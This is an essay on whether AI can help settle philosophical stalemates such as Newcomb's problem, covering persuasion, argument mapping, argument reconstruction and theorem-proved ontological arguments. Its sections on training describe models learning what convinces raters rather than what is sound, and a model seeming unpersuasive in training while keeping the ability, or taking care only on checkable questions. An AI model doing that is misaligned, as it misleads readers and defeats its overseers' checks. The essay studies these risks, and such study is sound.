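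A reader of Dai's 2019 essay suggested that philosophical confusion is just what a good statistical reasoner would feel after a surprise. Someone who sees a coin land tails after 1,000 heads becomes less sure how the coin behaves and investigates before betting again. This account works well for surprises about facts, but not for Newcomb's problem, where neither side expects to be surprised. A reader of Dai's 2023 post *Meta Questions about Metaphilosophy* complained that the concept of metaphilosophy is hopelessly broad, since anyone who thinks hard enough about any problem will arrive at it. The complaint is fair, and the concept's breadth helps explain why so few people work on the subject.

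It is also unclear how anyone would know that they had solved metaphilosophy. Another reader proposed building better and better models of philosophical reasoning, and trusting them once their answers consistently met one another's standards and agreed with careful human deliberation. Dai replied that every model could fail on whole classes of philosophical problems that nobody would test because nobody has thought of them yet. He thought it safer to give a group of the best philosophers and AI researchers a protected place to work without time pressure. This might be slow, since philosophers have already had a very long time.

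### Why philosophy may fall behind mathematics and code

In early 2024, image generators could produce impressive landscapes but often gave people four or six fingers. Dai saw this as a small example of how uneven AI abilities can be, and compared the reasons hands were hard to draw with the situation in philosophy.

| | Hands in images | Philosophy |
|---|---|---|
| Good training examples | scarce | scarce |
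| Share of the training data | small | small |
| Making more good examples | easy, by taking photographs | slow and difficult |
| Explicit understanding of the subject | good, from anatomy | poor |
| Recognising a good result | quick and easy | difficult |

Mathematics and computer code have the advantages that philosophy lacks, because programs can check the answers.

Dai was right that hands would be a temporary problem for image generators. He later reported that generators had become much better at drawing them, although several leading models of 2025 still couldn't count the fingers in a picture. Shown a picture with eight fingers, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok 3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet each answered ten, and ChatGPT 4o answered twelve. Newer models have since replaced all four. But for a while, AI systems were more reliable at drawing hands that satisfied viewers than at describing such drawings,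 and pessimists fear a similar gap in philosophy.

One reader objected that the landscapes might be just as wrong as the hands, and that people notice mistakes in hands more easily. Others disputed this, pointing out that generators drew faces well even though people look at faces very closely. If the objection is right, the outlook for philosophy is worse, because an unsound argument might be like a mountain range with impossible geology, which most viewers would admire without noticing the mistake.

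*Some Thoughts on Metaphilosophy* gives a more specific reason to expect a lag. Dai divides philosophical reasoning into proposing ideas and arguments, evaluating them, and changing how one does both in response to what one reads. Developers could train a model to imitate the evaluation, then search for the arguments it rates highest. Dai thinks this might work, but he doubts that developers can safely leave out the other two parts. Those are hard to train because there are too few examples of original ideas to learn from, and philosophers' standards change inside their heads. For instance, Gettier's cases changed what philosophers expected of a definition of knowledge, but a model trained on the journals would learn mostly from the arguments that came afterwards.

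The evidence that models' philosophical judgement lags behind their other skills is mixed. In Cooper and colleagues' study, extended reasoning did little to improve how well models graded critiques, but newer models graded them better than older ones did. Philosophical judgement is therefore improving, even if other skills are improving faster.

### How training comes to reward what convinces

Suppose a developer wants a model to write better essays on Newcomb's problem. There is no answer key, so the developer pays philosophers to read pairs of essays and choose the better one. They can't check either essay against the truth, so they choose the one they find more convincing. Training then strengthens whatever the winning essays tend to have in common. This will include soundness, as far as the philosophers can detect it, but it might also include a confident tone, a vivid example, a ready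 answer to the most common objection, or a weak premise placed where few readers question it. After enough rounds, the model has learned what convinces philosophers, which matches what is sound only as far as their judgement does.

This can happen without anyone intending it. A critic who commented on *AI doing philosophy = AI generating hands?* described it as a case of the "human simulator" problem. A model that predicts what its raters will approve of earns the same reward as a model that works out the truth when the raters are right, and more when they are wrong. The critic concluded that researchers should work on this general problem and not on philosophy in particular. But the problem is worse in philosophy than in most other fields, where somebody eventually discovers that the raters were wrong.

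Raters can also mark down a sound argument because its conclusion seems absurd to them. In another 2026 episode, Forethought discussed how selecting against "weird" results in moral reasoning could lock in something mediocre. If a developer hires only analytic philosophers as raters, the model will learn what persuades them, and philosophers from other traditions may barely recognise the result as philosophy. A chain of graders would pass these preferences on to later systems.

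### What being convinced is worth

An illustration with invented figures shows how more persuasive arguments can leave people knowing less. Suppose that a thesis is as likely to be true as false, and that you read an argument for it which is sound if the thesis is true and unsound if it is false. When humans write the arguments, sound ones convince readers 60% of the time and unsound ones 30% of the time. If you find yourself convinced, your confidence in the thesis should be

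(0.5 × 0.60) / (0.5 × 0.60 + 0.5 × 0.30) ≈ 67%.

Now suppose AI raises the two rates to 90% and 85%. If you are convinced, your confidence should be

(0.5 × 0.90) / (0.5 × 0.90 + 0.5 × 0.85) ≈ 51%.

The AI convinces 87.5% of readers, up from 45%, but being convinced is now almost no evidence that the thesis is true, because sound arguments used to convince readers twice as often as unsound ones and now do so only about 1.06 times as often. If readers who aren't convinced reject the thesis, the share who reach the right verdict falls from 65% to 52.5%, even though the AI has made sound arguments more convincing too. In reality, true theses also attract unsound arguments, which would make being convinced even weaker evidence.

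Most readers wouldn't know the rates had changed. They learned from human authors how far to trust the feeling of being convinced, so they would still believe the thesis with at least 67% confidence. Readers who did know would have to discount the AI's sound arguments along with its unsound ones, because they couldn't tell them apart. If a whole profession read such arguments, it might quickly converge on an answer, but its agreement would be very weak evidence that the answer was true.

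Researchers could test a real system by asking it to argue for one-boxing to one group of readers and for two-boxing to another. If it convinced nine in ten of each group, being convinced by it would be no evidence for either choice. *The Thin Line Between Comprehension and Persuasion in LLMs* (2025) found that language models were very persuasive in debates, but a high rate of persuasion doesn't show how much more persuasive their sound arguments are than their unsound ones.

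### Training for correctness without persuasiveness

A developer might respond by training AI specifically to be better at philosophy. Some writers on AI safety fear that this would make its errors harder to catch, because the model could defend a mistaken position against more objections. The training could also make it harder to notice that a model had acquired unintended aims, since the model could defend whatever those aims recommended with respectable philosophical arguments.

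An alternative is to train AI to be unusually good at finding correct answers and unusually bad at persuading people of incorrect ones. In one sketch of this approach, raters judge arguments on questions with provable answers, and the model loses reward for convincing them of something false. With the figures above, a model that gains a point for every reader it convinces would earn 45 points per 100 readers at the original rates and 87.5 at the AI's rates, so training would favour the more persuasive model. If it gained a point for each reader it convinced of a truth and lost one for each reader it convinced of a falsehood, the scores would be 15 (30 − 15) and 2.5 (45 − 42.5), and training would favour the less persuasive model.

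Developers can apply the penalty only where they know the answer, so it will help in philosophy only if the lesson carries over. It might, since models trained to behave badly in one narrow way have sometimes begun to behave badly in others. But a model might equally learn to recognise questions that developers can check and take care only with those. It might also appear unpersuasive during training while keeping the ability to persuade.

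Developers could also rely on AI only for formal proofs, which software can check. Philosophers have already proved some important results formally. In population ethics, which compares outcomes that contain different numbers of people, Gustaf Arrhenius proved that no theory can satisfy all of a short list of plausible conditions. But readers of such a proof still have to decide which condition to give up, and a persuasive AI could sway that decision too.

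### Replies to the pessimists

Critics can use AI too. If one system writes a misleading essay on Newcomb's problem, another can look for the flaw and point it out to readers. This would restore the value of being convinced as evidence that an argument is sound only if criticism works better against unsound arguments than against sound ones.

| Invented figures | Sound arguments convince | Unsound arguments convince | Confidence you should have if convinced |
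|---|---|---|---|
| Human authors | 60% | 30% | 67% |
| Persuasive AI | 90% | 85% | 51% |
| AI critics undo half the unsound persuasion and a tenth of the sound | 81% | 42.5% | 66% |
| AI critics undo half of both | 45% | 42.5% | 51% |

AI critics should be most useful for catching plain mistakes, such as a faulty inference or a false factual claim. They will probably be less useful in a stalemate, where they could also make denying a true premise more attractive.

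The chain of graders relies on people's ability to recognise better philosophy than they can write, and Bentham's Bulldog adds that it would be surprising if this ability stopped abruptly at some level of competence. That may be right, but people acquired the ability by reading human authors, who had far less opportunity to adapt to their readers' mistakes than a model trained on a vast number of ratings. Such a model is more like a forger who has studied the tests that art experts use, so people's success in judging human philosophy would be a poor guide to how well they would judge the model's.

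Persuasion could also favour the truth if models persuade best by giving people accurate facts and evidence. Stafford considers this possibility in *Language models are persuasive*, but he also describes a pessimistic outcome, an arms race in which each political side finds, distorts or invents facts for its models to use. Facts offer less protection in philosophy, since one-boxers and two-boxers already agree about how Newcomb's problem works.

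*Sophistry on steroids?* argues that some worries about persuasive AI may be overblown, and notes that AI seems to be about as persuasive as humans in many contexts. Its main concern is that a few powerful actors could dominate the "marketplace of arguments", the supply of arguments that people use to discuss moral and political questions. Something similar could happen in philosophy even if AI is no more persuasive than humans. If most philosophers developed their arguments with the same two or three AI systems, they would tend to miss the same objections.

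The critic who raised the "human simulator" problem also argued that people would notice if AIs were bad at philosophy and would not give them power, just as nobody would employ an AI mathematician that was bad at mathematics. This is a good reply when the incompetence is obvious, but it is weaker when a model has improved enough to win people's trust and still seems better at philosophy than it is.

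The same critic asked why philosophy needs special attention when AI could also recommend economic policies that look good but are actually bad. Dai answered that people can probably recover from bad economic policies, so these don't seriously threaten humanity's long-term survival or potential. A bad policy tends to cause unemployment or inflation, which people notice even if experts approved the policy. A mistaken ethical theory may produce no such warning, because those who accept it will judge its results by its own standards. Dai also worries that technology could let people make their present values permanent, and that many would do so to show loyalty to a religion or ideology. It might also be impossible to keep AI away from philosophy, since Carlsmith expects AIs to face philosophical questions that humans can't answer for them.

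Dai's answer is convincing for errors that people act on before they can reconsider, but less so for many academic stalemates. If AI wrongly persuaded the profession to accept two-boxing, later philosophers could reopen the question, as they did after Quine, provided some still had doubts.

Dai sees the difficulty of philosophy as a further reason to pause AI development. A pause would leave time for the breakthrough in metaphilosophy that Dai thinks is needed, one that would identify the right way to reflect on questions such as values and convince everyone. But universal agreement would not show that the breakthrough was correct, just as it would not show that an AI's answer to Newcomb's problem was correct. A theory that humans developed during a pause would at least not come from a system that had learned what convinces people.

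## The case for AI as a mapper and checker of arguments

Some people expect AI to help philosophy by mapping and checking arguments, even if it doesn't answer questions such as whether to take one box or two in Newcomb's problem. They think an AI system can read far more philosophy than any person could, record who holds which view and why, and test whether conclusions follow from their premises. Philosophers would still have to make up their own minds, but they would know which claims divide them and which arguments have failed.

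Noichl defends this middle position in *The purpose of philosophical AI will be*, an essay that AI Impacts published after it won a prize in a competition on automating wisdom and philosophy. In informal tests, he found that the models of 2024 struggled to apply a familiar form of argument to an unfamiliar subject, became inconsistent in long arguments, and produced stale debates with one another. He doubted that such systems would soon write philosophy worth reading, though he knew that predictions of this kind age badly. He had complained in his draft that models couldn't reliably name the European countries that begin with Q, but when he used a newer model to check the draft for typos, its comments included the correct answer, that there are none.

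Noichl therefore asks what models can already do reliably. His answer is language tasks of medium difficulty, repeated many thousands of times. This gives a lower bound on AI's usefulness to philosophy, which holds even if later models reason much better than he expected. Clay and Ontiveros argue in *Philosophers Ought to Develop, Theorize About, and Use Philosophically Relevant AI* that AI tools could have a far larger effect on philosophy, as large as that of the invention of writing, and that philosophers should help build them.

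### A map of a thousand papers

Noichl's pilot study mapped the philosophy of AI. He collected the open-access papers on the subject in PhilArchive, an online philosophy archive. He added articles that mentioned artificial intelligence, machine learning or deep learning and had appeared in ten respected English-language journals in the previous 20 years. After he removed bad scans, non-English texts and texts that weren't philosophy, 1,025 papers remained.

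A small language model first picked out phrases that might name a philosophical position, though many were useless, such as "schools of thought" and "moderate defense". GPT-4o then went through each paper with these candidates. For every position it found, it recorded a name, a definition drawn from the text, a score from −1 (the author argues against it) to 1 (the author argues for it), and the passage showing the author's stance. This produced 6,059 distinct positions. Noichl used them to place the papers on a two-dimensional map, where papers on similar topics sit close together but those that take opposite sides on a topic move apart.

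The map looks sensible. It places philosophy of mind, the moral status of AI, and AI's effects on society in separate regions. It also shows some of the field's known splits, including one over John Searle's Chinese room argument. Searle imagines a person who answers questions in Chinese by following rules, without understanding the language, and concludes that running a program is not enough for understanding. Papers that accept the argument and papers that reject it form separate clusters, and, as expected, the clusters also differ over whether thinking is a kind of computation.

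If a map looks right to someone who knows the field, that is only weak evidence that it is accurate, because the person could easily overlook a few dozen misfiled papers. The essay reports no comparison between GPT-4o's scores and a human reader's. The list also contains about six positions for every paper, so many of the labels probably occur only once or are different names for the same view.

The map's main limitation for studying stalemates is that it records what authors accept and reject but omits their reasons. It can show that a group of philosophers rejects the Chinese room argument, but not which premise they deny.

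### How to map an argument

An argument map supplies those reasons in a diagram where each claim has its own box and arrows show which claims support or attack others. The idea is much older than language models. *GroundWork* (2026), which describes a map that people and a model can share while they work through a set of documents, mentions two earlier tools. gIBIS stored a group's deliberations as a network of issues, positions and arguments, and Araucaria helped people diagram the reasoning in a text. Both tools needed people to do the reading, which a language model can now do.

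The method has five steps, which Newcomb's problem can illustrate. First, the mapper extracts the claims from each text and rewrites them as short sentences that make sense on their own, leaving out jokes, repetition and scene-setting. A one-boxer's essay might yield "People who take one box nearly always get a million", and a two-boxer's might yield "Your choice cannot change what is in the box".

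Next, the mapper supplies the premises that authors left unstated. Your choice can't change the contents, but that doesn't by itself imply that you should take both boxes. The two-boxer also needs a premise about what makes a choice rational, and authors often omit such premises because they find them obvious.

The mapper then draws arrows to show which claims support or attack which others. Pirozelli, Rocha and colleagues (2026), in *An LLM-Based System for Argument Mining*, have a model start from the main conclusion, find the claims that bear on it directly, and repeat the search for each of those claims. They also distinguish rebuttals from undercuts. Suppose someone infers from a wet lawn that it rained. A *rebuttal* denies that the lawn is wet. An *undercut* accepts that it is wet but points out that the sprinkler was on all night, so the wet lawn doesn't show that it rained. The two-boxers'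 usual reply to "Why ain'cha rich?" is an undercut, because it accepts that one-boxers end up richer but denies that this makes them rational.

Some mapping tools leave out information needed to map a stalemate. The prompt in *Graphionale* (2026) limits the model to arrows of support, which are enough to follow one author's reasoning but not to show a dispute. The workflow in *Guided Reasoning* (2024) keeps only the strongest links between arguments, so that the map forms a tree. A tree is easy to read, but it can hide that a single claim matters to several arguments.

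After drawing the arrows, the mapper merges claims that differ only in wording. Finally, it marks who accepts each claim.

| Claim | One-boxers | Two-boxers |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The predictor is right 99% of the time | accept | accept |
| 2. Your choice cannot change what is in the opaque box | accept | accept |
| 3. Whatever is in the box, taking both gets you $1,000 more | accept | accept |
| 4. People who take one box nearly always end up richer | accept | accept |
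| 5. When you work out what each choice is worth, you should treat the choice as evidence about the contents | accept | reject |
| 6. If one choice pays more whatever the contents are, and your choice does not cause the contents, you should make it | reject | accept |
| 7. A rational way of choosing should leave people richer than its rivals do | accept | reject |

The two sides agree on all the facts about the game but disagree about three claims about rational choice. Their disagreement may come down to whether you should hold the contents of the box fixed when you compare your options. If you should, claim 6 is right and claim 5 is wrong. Claim 7 then needs to be qualified, because the fair comparison is between people who face the same contents.

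A decision theorist would already know all of this, and in any stalemate the people most involved learn the least from a map of the arguments. A map would be more useful to the many philosophers who gave no answer on Newcomb's problem in the PhilPapers Survey. It could also help specialists when the literature on their dispute has grown too large for anyone to read, because they may not know all the arguments.

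### How accurately models reconstruct arguments

A map is only useful if the model has understood the texts. Betz and Richardson (2021) made an early attempt to measure this in *DeepA2*. They trained a small language model to turn short passages into premises and a conclusion. To make each test passage, they took a valid argument about an everyday subject, such as cooking or badminton, wrote it up as prose, removed some premises and added irrelevant sentences. The model then had to recover the argument, and a theorem prover, a program that tests whether a conclusion follows from its premises, checked the result.

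About 70% of the model's reconstructions were valid, meaning the conclusion followed from the premises. When Betz and Richardson had it try 16 ways of turning a text into an argument, at least one produced a valid reconstruction for nearly every passage. But a valid reconstruction can still be wrong. Among the reconstructions whose conclusion differed from the intended one, 68% were valid.

Sometimes no single reconstruction is right. Betz and Richardson give the example of a passage that opposes destroying human embryos on the grounds that it is wrong to kill innocent human beings. A mapper could add the premise that an embryo is an innocent human being, or only that *if* killing innocent human beings is wrong, then killing an embryo is wrong. Both versions are valid and fit the text. But on the first, critics should argue about what an embryo is, while on the second it is unclear what they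 should argue about. Where the map shows the sides disagreeing therefore depends partly on the mapper's choices. A biased mapper could also give one side less plausible premises than that side would have chosen.

Later systems used the prover while reconstructing arguments. In *ReviewScore*, a 2025 system for analysing reviewers' criticisms of AI research papers, a model writes out the argument and translates it into formal logic, and a solver program tests whether the conclusion follows. If it doesn't, the model tries again. Ryu, Chu and colleagues extended the approach to arguments of any kind, including fallacious ones, in *Argument Reconstruction as Supervision for Critical Thinking in LLMs* (2026). They also had a model check each reconstruction against the original text for distorted, missing and unnecessary premises.

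| Method | Valid reconstructions | How often a judge found it more faithful to the text than the new system |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, prompting alone | 59.2% | 44.6% |
| GPT-5.2 with maximum reasoning, prompting alone | 80.8% | 48.8% |
| The *ReviewScore* method | 100% | 21.4% |
| The new system | 100% | not applicable |

The perfect scores for validity are less impressive than they look, since both systems keep revising an argument until the solver accepts it. The *ReviewScore* method often achieved validity by distorting the text, for example by turning a generalisation from evidence into a strict deduction. The new system avoided much of this distortion, but it was hardly more faithful than GPT-5.2 on its own. A language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, judged faithfulness, and it agreed with human judgements 89.5% of the time.

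One can also make almost any argument valid by adding the premise "If these premises are true, then the conclusion is true." Ryu and colleagues use premises of this form for arguments that were never meant as strict deductions. For "Why ain'cha rich?", the extra premise would be "If one-boxers nearly always end up richer, then one-boxing is rational." The argument then passes the solver's test, and the new premise contains everything that two-boxers dispute. This is a reasonable way to map arguments, but readers learn very little from a certificate of validity about how good an argument is.

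Pirozelli and colleagues tested their system on 42 short textbook arguments about everyday and philosophical topics. It found the main conclusion 92.5% of the time and got about 81% of the links between claims right. Two human judges rated the unstated premises it supplied 2.86 out of 3 on average. In one of the passages, David Hume argues that nothing is demonstrable unless its denial implies a contradiction, and that we can conceive of any being as not existing without contradiction, so nobody can demonstrate that any being exists. The system added the unstated premise that conceiving of a being's non-existence counts as conceiving it *distinctly*, which a defender of proofs of God's existence might well deny.

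These passages averaged only 332 characters, about a short paragraph. On longer student essays, a simplified version of the system scored close to zero at finding the links that human annotators had marked. Much of that failure came from a scoring rule that counted a claim only if the system selected exactly the same words as the annotators. When Pirozelli and colleagues gave the system the correct claims, its score rose to about 23 out of 100, but an older system built for such data scored 56. The maps also varied considerably between runs. None of these tests used a full-length philosophy paper, let alone the hundreds of papers that make up a stalemate.

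### Finding where the sides part

*Can LLMs Anticipate Their Cruxes?* (Reber, Reber and colleagues, 2026) gives a reason to map a disagreement rather than just ask a model what the disagreement depends on. The researchers had models repeatedly forecast 59 basketball games and 15 other events, and looked for the *cruxes*, which they define as questions on which the forecasts differed and whose answers could have changed the prediction. They also asked models to name the cruxes in advance. The questions the models named matched the real cruxes less often than a random shuffle would have. Before one game, a model suggested that free throws might be decisive, but the forecasts differed over how many turnovers one team had forced in an earlier match.

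Reading one finished forecast helped but still missed many cruxes. The researchers had to compare forecasts in pairs to find the rest. They also mention CruxBench, a test in which models name a question and are scored by how far its answer moves a prediction market. The strongest model scored 0.016 bits, against 0.007 for a baseline that picked the moment at random. These studies concern forecasts, and a model would probably do better on Newcomb's problem, where it can repeat what textbooks say. In a less familiar dispute, it would be safer to have the model compare what the two sides wrote.

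In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2025) mapped a real dispute among experts. They used several language models to extract 1,943 conclusions about AI, with the reasoning behind them, from interviews on the Lex Fridman podcast, and to sort the premises into current facts, forecasts, causal claims, definitions and values. They then compared optimists with pessimists, looked for premises that could not both be true, and separated root disagreements from those that would disappear once the root was resolved.

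Optimistic and pessimistic conclusions about whether AI threatens human survival contradicted each other in 82% of pairs, mostly because of differences over forecasts and causes. Only 26% of the pairs about whether AI harms human relationships were contradictory, so many apparent opponents could both have been right. In one comparison about relationships, Eugenia Kuyda, who founded a company that makes AI companions, cited measured reductions in loneliness. The neuroscientist Andrew Huberman did not dispute the measurements, but he doubted that feeling less lonely with an artificial partner was the good that people should be measuring. Their disagreement resembles a philosophical stalemate because more evidence about loneliness would not resolve it.

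The speakers left 42.5% of their value premises unstated, compared with about 9% of their factual ones. This supports the mappers' claim that people tend to leave out the premises that matter most in disputes about values. Many of the value premises in the models' output are therefore guesses, though two human coders checked the results for a sample of thirty speakers.

Labelling a disagreement can itself be controversial. *TruthSplit* (2026) has a model classify disputes as differences in values, definitions, assumptions or priorities. Someone who thinks one-boxers and two-boxers in Newcomb's problem merely use "rational" in two senses would call their dispute a difference in definitions and consider it nearly settled. Most one-boxers and two-boxers would say that they have different assumptions about the same thing, so a model's choice of either label would favour one of these views over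 the other.

### Whether maps bring experts closer together

No published study appears to show that argument maps make divided experts agree. The closest evidence, from attempts to resolve disagreements about AI risk through long discussion, is discouraging. According to 80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* (2024), AI experts in one forecasting tournament gave an average 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, while "superforecasters", people with unusually good prediction records, gave 0.38%. The two groups' estimates converged very little.

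The tournament's organisers later tried a more intensive format. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes how they brought together 22 forecasters and experts who disagreed about the danger. Koçak and colleagues compare their work with an exercise of this kind and report that months of structured interaction produced little convergence, but identified much the same cruxes as their models did. They therefore offer their method to onlookers who want to understand a debate, and they do not expect it to reconcile the participants.

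Ordinary users may not find maps pleasant either. More than 1,500 people took part in a field experiment on discussing the news online, and some used platforms that display arguments visually. These platforms did not significantly reduce people's negative feelings during the discussion, apparently because users found them unfamiliar and frustrating.

A better test for philosophy could use Cullen and Sharma's design. They randomly assigned people to read the same argument about immigration as a map or as prose, and asked for their views before and after. Researchers could do the same with philosophers and with both sides of a stalemate. They should also record whether the philosophers came to agree about *what* they disagree on, since a map could produce that agreement without changing anyone's answer.

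### What theorem provers found in arguments for God's existence

Mapping leaves people to judge whether an argument works. If someone states the argument in a formal language, a computer can do part of the judging. The best-known example in philosophy is the ontological argument, which tries to prove that God exists from premises about the concept of God alone. The mathematician Kurt Gödel wrote a version in 1970 that starts from "positive" properties, which are roughly perfections. In simplified form, his premises are:

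1. For every property, either it or its opposite is positive, but not both.
2. Anything that a positive property necessarily implies is also positive.
3. Being God-like, which means having every positive property, is positive.
4. Positive properties are necessarily positive.
5. Existing necessarily is positive.

The first two premises imply that every positive property could have an instance. If a positive property were impossible, it would imply every property, including its own opposite, and both would then be positive, which the premises rule out. So a God-like being is possible. Such a being would have every positive property, so it would exist necessarily. In the logics philosophers normally use for this argument, whatever could exist necessarily does exist necessarily, and so God exists.

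Christoph Benzmüller and Bruno Woltzenlogel Paleo began to check this reasoning by computer in 2013. *Computer Science and Metaphysics* (2019) recounts how the theorem prover Leo-II found that Gödel's premises, as he wrote them, contradict one another. The fault lies in his definition of a thing's *essence* as a property that necessarily implies all the thing's other properties. His definition of necessary existence relies on this one, since it says that a thing exists necessarily if each of its essences must have an instance.

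Nothing could be different from itself, so the property of being different from itself trivially implies every other property, and Gödel's definition makes it an essence of everything. Nothing could then exist necessarily, because that would require something to be different from itself. But premise 5 makes necessary existence positive, and positive properties could have instances, so something could exist necessarily, which is a contradiction. When the logician Dana Scott copied out the argument, he added that a thing must have its essence. This removes the contradiction, because nothing is different from itself and so that property is no longer an essence of anything.

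The inconsistency in Gödel's original premises means they cannot all be true. It was a hidden error like the one Russell found in Frege's system, and it went unnoticed for more than forty years, though most commentators had worked from Scott's version. Scott's premises are consistent, and the computer confirmed that his conclusion follows from them. But consistent premises can still be false. An atheist can deny that properties divide neatly into positive and negative, and a theorem prover cannot determine whether they do.

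Provers can also show what else a set of premises implies. *Gödel's and Scott's Variants of the Ontological Argument in Lean 4* (2026) lists what provers can check, such as which premises a proof uses and whether those premises imply "modal collapse", the result that everything true is necessarily true. Scott's version does imply it, as the philosopher Howard Sobel had already shown by hand. In that version, a God-like being's essence implies everything that is true of it, which includes being such that you had tea this morning. If the being exists necessarily, you could not have skipped the tea. Many theists would find this unacceptable, and researchers are still looking for versions that avoid it. *Demodalising Gödel's God?* (2026) is among the latest studies.

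Annika Kanckos and Woltzenlogel Paleo proved Scott's conclusion by hand in a logic called KB, which assumes less than S5, the system philosophers often use for the argument. Critics can therefore no longer reject the argument by objecting only to S5's extra assumptions.

Paul Oppenheimer and Edward Zalta had an earlier success with the ontological argument of Anselm, the eleventh-century theologian who defined God as that than which nothing greater can be conceived. They had formalised his argument with three premises. In *A Computationally-Discovered Simplification of the Ontological Argument* (2011), they reported that the theorem prover Prover9 had derived the conclusion from the single premise that if the greatest conceivable thing does not exist, then one can conceive of something greater.

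If the greatest conceivable thing does not exist, then by the premise something conceivable is greater than it. In Oppenheimer and Zalta's logic, that comparison can be true only if the phrase "the greatest conceivable thing" refers to something, and nothing conceivable is greater than what it refers to. This is a contradiction, so the greatest conceivable thing exists.

The result showed that the other two premises were unnecessary in this formalisation, but it did not make the argument any more likely to be sound. The remaining premise includes the assumption that the phrase refers to something, which a sceptic would want to see defended separately. Someone who doubts that there is any such thing, existing or not, now has a single premise to reject. Philosophers still disagree about whether the formal version captures what Anselm meant, which is a question of interpretation.

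### Proofs in moral philosophy

Some people propose that AI should write new philosophical proofs as well as check old ones. Many important results in moral philosophy are proofs that a set of attractive principles leads to a surprising conclusion or a contradiction. In 1955, John Harsanyi proved that if individuals and society both have preferences that satisfy certain conditions of rationality, and society never goes against what everyone prefers, then society must value outcomes by a weighted sum of individuals' utilities. Amanda Askell has proved that a few plausible principles imply that some infinite worlds cannot be compared. The mathematics in such proofs is often fairly easy, but it is hard to find a set of principles that gives an interesting result. AI could search through a great many such sets.

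In a small informal trial, a supporter of this idea asked Claude for three new impossibility proofs. The first claimed that moral uncertainty does not offer a way around Arrhenius's theorem in population ethics, which its reader found somewhat interesting but fairly obvious. The second concerned theories that give weight both to total welfare and to the people with the most serious complaints, but its result simply followed from one of its definitions. The third was a special case of a theorem that Amartya Sen had published in 1970. A critic then noticed that the proof about uncertainty introduced a principle it never used. Nobody had checked the proofs formally, and three attempts are little evidence of what stronger models could do. They do suggest that important results are harder to produce than valid proofs, and a theorem prover cannot test for importance.

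Better proofs would still face the objection that a valid proof only moves the dispute to its premises. Parfit's mere addition paradox shows how this happens. It compares three possible populations, using numbers for how well each person's life goes.

| Population | People and welfare | Total | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 people at 100 | 1,000 | 100 |
| A+ | 10 people at 100 and 10 more at 20 | 1,200 | 60 |
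| B | 20 people at 70 | 1,400 | 70 |

A+ seems at least as good as A, because it only adds people whose lives are worth living. B seems better than A+, because it has higher total and average welfare and perfect equality. So B is better than A, although everyone in A is better off than anyone in B. One can repeat these steps to argue that a vast population of people whose lives are barely worth living would be better than A. Parfit called this the Repugnant Conclusion.

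The reasoning is valid, but philosophers have responded to it differently. Some accept the conclusion. Others deny that adding people with lives worth living never makes things worse. A few deny that if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A must be better than C. Philosophers sum this up by saying that one person's *modus ponens* (accepting the premises and therefore the conclusion) is another's *modus tollens* (rejecting the conclusion and therefore a premise). Critics have resisted Harsanyi's theorem in a similar way, by denying that the utilities in it measure how well people's lives go.

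The objection is correct, but such proofs are still useful. Before Parfit, a philosopher could hold all of these principles and reject the Repugnant Conclusion without noticing a problem. Now she has to say which of these commitments she gives up. If a model produced many such results, philosophers would know much more precisely what each position requires them to accept or give up, and some positions might turn out to require more than their defenders are willing to accept. Much would depend on who chose the positions to examine. A system that looked only for awkward consequences of consequentialism would make deontology seem to have few problems of its own, even if every proof it published was valid.

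A checked proof can settle more when people share their starting points, as mathematics shows. In October 2026, OpenAI announced in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* that it was publishing 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model. Many came with proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. OpenAI warned that the results without such proofs could contain errors. Mathematicians still have to confirm that the formal statement in a Lean proof matches the manuscript's claim. Once they have, hardly anyone will dispute the theorem, because nearly all mathematicians accept the axioms behind it.

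Philosophers could put causal and evidential decision theory through the same process. Both already have mathematical formulations, and a prover would probably find each consistent. It could then prove that, in Newcomb's problem, causal decision theory recommends taking both boxes and evidential decision theory recommends taking only one, but both sides have always known this. Deciding between the theories would require a premise about whether to hold the opaque box's contents fixed, and one side or the other would reject any such premise.

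## The case that lasting disagreement is not a fault to repair

Philosophers may go on disagreeing about Newcomb's problem if one side or the other will reject any premise that could settle it. Optimists about AI would count that as a failure, but some philosophers would not. They may doubt that agreement in their field is evidence of truth, think that a healthy philosophical community would never agree, or value the thinking more than the answers. Some questions may also have no answer that holds for every reasoner.

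### What agreement among philosophers is worth

Smith (2024), in *Philosophical Agreement and Philosophical Progress*, argues that for most philosophical questions we have no good reason to take agreement among philosophers as a sign of truth, though that is usually why people want it. She calls such agreement "epistemically uninformative", meaning that it gives people not even a weak reason to believe the view agreed on.

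Her argument starts from a theorem that the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. Suppose voters choose between two answers, nobody simply copies anyone else, and each voter has a better than even chance of being right. Then the larger the group, the more likely its majority is to be right. If each voter's chance is below one half, a larger group makes the majority more likely to be wrong.

| Each philosopher's chance of being right | Majority of 11 is right | Majority of 101 is right | Majority of 1,001 is right |
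|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 63% | 84% | 99.9% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 45% | 37% | 16% | 0.1% |

Smith thinks philosophers are independent enough for the theorem. They read one another constantly, but journals want original work, so agreeing with a famous colleague does little for a career. But she doubts that we have good reason to think philosophers do better than chance, because people judge evidence in ways that favour what they already believe, a tendency psychologists call myside bias. In a 1979 experiment, Lord, Ross and Lepper showed supporters and opponents of the death penalty two invented studies, one finding that it deters murder and the other that it doesn't. Each side found the study that supported its own view more convincing. Intelligence doesn't seem to protect against this bias, although most of the evidence comes from university students.

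Philosophers will therefore tend to keep the answer they start with, whether it is right or wrong. Whether the majority is reliable depends on how many started out right, which nobody can find out without already knowing the answer. Smith allows for exceptions, such as belief in a world outside the mind. Nearly everyone holds that belief before studying philosophy, and if they are right, the bias does no harm.

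Technical questions might also be exceptions, since few people have convictions about them beforehand. But students can acquire convictions early. The philosopher G. A. Cohen noticed that most of his contemporaries at Oxford accepted the distinction that Quine attacked, while most of those who studied at Harvard, where Quine taught, did not. Newcomb's problem is also technical, yet Nozick's friends were soon calling one another silly over it. If Smith's argument is right, the fact that 73% of decision theorists favour taking two boxes is no evidence for two-boxing.

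Scientists are just as biased as philosophers, but they mostly agree about what counts as evidence, and experiments keep producing more of it. Eighteenth-century chemists explained burning by the release of a substance called phlogiston. They kept revising the theory to fit new experiments, many by Antoine-Laurent Lavoisier, but by the early 1800s revisions could no longer make it fit and the field had abandoned it.

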